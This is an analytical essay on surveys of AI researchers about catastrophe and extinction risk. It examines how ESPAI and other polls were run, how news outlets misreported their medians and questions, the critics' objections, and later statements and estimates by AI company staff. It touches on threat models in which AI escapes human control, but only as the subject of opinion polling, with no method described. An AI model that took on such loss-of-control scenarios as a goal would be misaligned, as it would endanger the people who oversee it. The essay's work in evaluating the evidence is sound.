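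The method of asking also affected the ranking. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked eighth when all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. The same risk ranked twentieth in the severity ratings, which only people with relevant expertise gave.

The study comes closer than ESPAI to providing the inputs for the break-even formula, because experts judged each risk twice. The experts first assumed that governments and companies would continue as at present, and then assumed that these groups would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% under the first assumption and about 12% under the second. For competition between developers, it fell from 16.6% to about 7%. These differences are estimates of how much action would help. However, the steps were deliberately left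 vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies, and they weren't asked what those policies would cost.

The survey's findings on responsibility can be used as a measure of expert opinion, without treating them as forecasts. Experts assigned the main responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Who should act is partly a question of values, so no future event could prove the answer wrong. A government that wants to know whom the profession would hold responsible can use these judgments directly, provided it takes into account that 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America.

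The study is less consistent about its probabilities. It warns that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that its 10% mark is only a reference level. But it later argues that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and probably require action. That argument depends on reading the probabilities as forecasts. Even with pragmatic steps, five risks remained above 10%, at 11% or 12%. If the experts overstated these risks by a fifth, the true figures would all be 10% or below.

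The study gives several reasons to suspect such an error. Its participants had no record of accurate forecasting, people who were already worried may have been more likely to volunteer, and a small change to the definition of a catastrophe could move a risk across the threshold. A regulator could reasonably use the ranking to choose which risks to examine first. But if it ordered a company to stop work because of a 12% estimate, it would have only the experts' opinions to justify the number.

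## What can fairly be claimed from the surveys in public debate?

The best-known public claim about these surveys appeared in the New York Times in March 2023. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They then wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had taken a survey in 2022, and that half of them saw a 10% or greater chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

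The survey was the second wave of ESPAI. It had 738 respondents, but AI Impacts gave each version of the extinction question to only a random part of them. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the website Warp News, counted how many people answered each relevant question:

| Question in 2022 | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 162 | Median 10% |
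| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances in general | 149 | Median 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming HLMI exists | 559 | Median 5%; 48% answered at least 10% |

The word "half" is accurate for the first question, since a median of 10% means that at least half of the 162 respondents answered 10% or more. But the essay left out the part about control, so readers would think the figure came from the general question, which had a median of 5%. With 162 answers, the margin of error for a share near half is about eight percentage points either way.

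The essay also misdescribes the respondents. AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, regardless of their employer. Some worked at leading AI companies, but others may have been doctoral students who had never worked on a commercial system.

Other versions of the claim left out different words. Sundin quotes one from Harris's website, which kept the part about control but left out disempowerment, and one by the physicist Max Tegmark in TIME, which left out both. In Tegmark's version, half of the field puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher. The survey had no question about extinction alone, so we can't tell from it how many researchers believe that.

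Sundin's main objection is also mistaken. He divides the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts invited and reports a response rate of 4%. Most of the other respondents never saw the question, so the relevant figure is the survey's response rate of 17%.

He is more convincing when he shows how easily the same survey could produce a cheerful headline, which he parodies as "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" On average, respondents gave good outcomes a probability of 50%, but only 24 points of that were for "extremely good" ones. Most respondents gave neither extreme a probability of 50% or more, but he found that 110 did so for an extremely good outcome and 50 for an extremely bad one.

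The aeroplane comparison has a different problem. Engineers who gave an aeroplane a 10% chance of crashing would base that figure on test results and the records of similar aircraft, so a passenger would be right to treat it as a forecast. Sundin, by contrast, compares the AI researchers to the Wright brothers being asked in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. The aeroplane comparison also leaves out the purpose of the flight. Many respondents who saw a serious chance of disaster expected AI to do more good than harm, and a passenger who needs an operation in another city might accept a risk that a holidaymaker wouldn't.

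Later waves of the survey better support the central number. In 2023, 51% of those who saw the question about control answered at least 10%, and in 2024 the share was also 51% across the three versions combined. A writer could therefore make a claim close to the essay's today, as long as they described the respondents and the question correctly.

### Two ways to misread 5%

Gizmodo's headline about a 5% chance of extinction presented the median of the 2023 answers as a fact. The headline could have given 16% by using the mean of the same answers, or 10% by using the question about control. A measurement of the risk itself wouldn't depend on such choices.

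Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought the chance was 5%. That majority was the 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes *at least* a 5% chance. Omitting "at least" makes it seem that people who answered 30% or 80% had answered 5%.

The opposite mistake is to read the 5% median as a share of people, as in "only about 5% of researchers see a high chance of extinction". This makes concern sound rarer than it is, because the median doesn't show how many people gave high answers. If 5% of researchers were certain of extinction and everyone else ruled it out, the median would be 0%. In the 2024 answers, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

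Smaller errors can matter as much. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high. It also quoted a sentence from the researchers' paper saying that up to 51.4% of respondents saw a "greater than 10 percent" chance. That can't be right, because the median answer to that question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half had answered above 10%. The paper should have said "at least 10%", as its summary does.

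Claims about agreement need the same care. TIME wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", though about 70% wanted more of it. The campaign group PauseAI reports that 82% of the 2022 respondents believe the control problem is important. The question was about computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system with badly specified goals could do great harm while pursuing them. The 82% includes 24% who called the problem only "moderately important". When AI Impacts asked how valuable it was to work on the problem at the time, compared with other problems in AI, 40% said it was less valuable and 27% said it was more valuable.

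Writers can also understate concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that "our survey suggests not", because only about 3% of respondents to the University College London survey named existential risk when asked for their one main worry. But someone whose main worry is misinformation may also be concerned about extinction.

People also keep citing old figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 AI models' answers to the general extinction question with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 wave. The models' figure is twice that wave's median of 5%, but the same as the 2024 median of 10%. Agreement between models and researchers wouldn't make either figure more credible, since language models learn from text that includes articles about these surveys.

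### Does the survey create the alarm it reports?

Some researchers object to the survey itself. Scientific American collected their criticisms under the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article can't support this headline, because nobody can know that a survey exaggerates a risk without knowing how large the risk is. The article's more modest criticism is that the questions and the organisation behind them encourage alarming answers.

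Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them take the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and that some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. The second objection is fair for the question about long-run effects. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of extremely bad effects if it does, sees a 5% chance of those effects overall. A headline that reported the 10% without the assumption would double that researcher's estimate.

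The assumption of HLMI doesn't explain the survey's most famous results, though. Respondents weren't told to assume HLMI when answering the extinction question, yet their average answer in 2023 was higher than for the question that included the assumption.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would come about, and that this distracts from more urgent problems. His case suggests that respondents may give a probability without thinking the question deserves one. Grace partly concedes the vagueness, writing in the AI Impacts FAQ that some respondents described catastrophes other than extinction in their comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave.

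Dietterich also doubted that most respondents do a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts didn't ask them to. In its 2022 questionnaire, it told them that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses". His doubt is a strong objection to reading the answers as forecasts, but a survey of opinion can reasonably collect guesses, provided that nobody presents them as the results of an analysis.

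Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI don't want this movement to set the field's agenda. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that AI Impacts spends about $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias, which she argues would be a strange use of the money if funders required biased results.

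Grace's reply is persuasive against the suggestion that AI Impacts bends its results, but it doesn't address the subtler influence of choosing what to ask. An organisation can collect honest answers and still shape public debate by asking about extinction year after year. She told Scientific American that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. That is reasonable, but the survey shows how researchers answer when asked about extinction, not how much they think about it otherwise.

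Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts' choice of whom to survey. AI Impacts doesn't recruit from FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might well give different answers, so "AI researchers" in a headline should mean people who publish at the six general venues.

### "Nobody in AI is worried"

Grace defends the survey mainly as evidence against the once-common claim that people who work on AI don't worry about it ending in catastrophe. Some sincere exceptions are enough to refute a claim about everybody. In 2024 about 760 answers put the risk at 10% or more. Even if most of these were careless, many worried researchers would remain.

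The argument depends only on what researchers believe, so it holds no matter how badly they predict the future. It doesn't require a representative sample either. The weaker claim that *hardly anyone* in AI is worried is harder to refute, because it depends on the views of the large majority who didn't reply. For that claim to be true, worried researchers would have to be far more willing than others to take part, which is unlikely but not impossible.

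The survey asks directly about concern, and in 2024 more than 40% of respondents thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The probabilities respondents give for disaster may not express worry on their own. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field's inaction seems to come less from confidence that AI will go well than from a vague sense that things go well by default. People with that attitude might give a 10% chance of disaster and carry on as before.

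Grace writes that the answers show that "the default assumption in confident safety was mistaken". That goes too far, because the answers show only that not all experts are confident in safety. Whether such confidence is mistaken depends on AI itself, and experts can be wrong about their own subject. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that optimists point to overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, two widely feared disasters that didn't happen, and say people prevented them by noticing and fixing the problems. If they are right, the worry about Y2K may have been useful and correct even though the forecasts of disaster failed.

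### Signatures, single voices and a small poll

By the autumn of 2026, journalists had newer evidence of opinion in the field than ESPAI's answers from December 2024. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the automation of AI research.

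The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google and Meta. ESPAI includes few such people. They also signed a specific request, which takes more commitment than anonymously giving a number in a few seconds.

But a list of signatures doesn't show how many employees read the statement and refused to sign, and those who disagreed had no way to sign against it. Some may have signed because their chief executive had, or held back because theirs hadn't. ESPAI promises anonymity and counts answers of 0% in the same way as answers of 50%.

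The statement also contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction. The L.A. Times described it as urging the government "to coordinate a global slowdown", but the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which they said society "may need". They differed on how necessary a slowdown is. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that countries and companies must slow the race to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination.

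Individual estimates attracted more attention. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that they "earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of extinction within the next ten years at more than 10%. The L.A. Times article reported this accurately, but the summary at the top attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade".

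The summary attributed one man's estimate to a group and moved his deadline from 2036 to 2030, apparently by combining it with Coxon's. The change of date makes a large difference, because if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only 4 to 5 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030.

Hubinger's estimate isn't comparable with the 10% median in ESPAI either. He was talking about extinction within ten years, while the general survey question includes disempowerment and has no time limit. Someone could answer 10% in the survey and still think Hubinger's figure far too high. Other quoted estimates also answer different questions, so nobody can rank or average them. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* gives about 50% for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no stated period. It gives 70% within three years for Marcus Williams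 of OpenAI, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk. "Calculate" suggests a method, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the same day, quotes the view that people who give such numbers are offering "their gut feeling". A named person can at least explain the feeling, say what the estimate depends on and answer questions. Someone who has worked inside a leading company may also know things that most survey respondents don't.

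One researcher's estimate doesn't show whether colleagues agree. Reporters are also more likely to quote a researcher who says 50% than one who says 1%. O'Donovan and her colleagues complained, in comments reported by Tech Brew (2025), that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among researchers. A broad survey includes people who would never post their estimate online.

The Cybernews poll from October 2026 is recent, but it has less reach than ESPAI and doesn't offer the inside knowledge of someone like Hubinger. Besides the 39.2% who wanted to slow the most advanced systems, Playtech reports that 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. In total, 54.9% wanted to slow down or pause. This is probably the source of Sandle's report that more than half of researchers favour slowing or stopping, so readers shouldn't count the two reports as separate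 evidence.

With so few respondents, the true share could be from about 45% to 65% even if the sample was random. But the poll suggests that the autumn's debate hadn't made loss of control everyone's main fear. When asked for the greatest risk over the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

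### Sentences a writer could use, and some to avoid

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In a survey from late 2024, about half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment." | Supported | It gives the date, limits the claim to people who replied and keeps disempowerment. |
| "It isn't true that nobody who works in AI worries about a catastrophe." | Supported | Hundreds of survey answers and many public statements contradict the claim. None of them shows that the worry is correct. |
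| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction." | Supported with a qualification | The writer should add that only about one in ten of those invited replied, so the share in the whole field could be well above or below half. |
| "Scientists have found that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity." | Unsupported | The 10% is the middle of widely scattered guesses, which also cover disempowerment. Nobody has measured the risk. |
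| "Most AI researchers want to slow AI down." | Unsupported | In ESPAI's 2024 wave, 34% preferred a slower pace. The 55% in the Cybernews poll includes people who wanted a pause and comes from only 103 researchers. |
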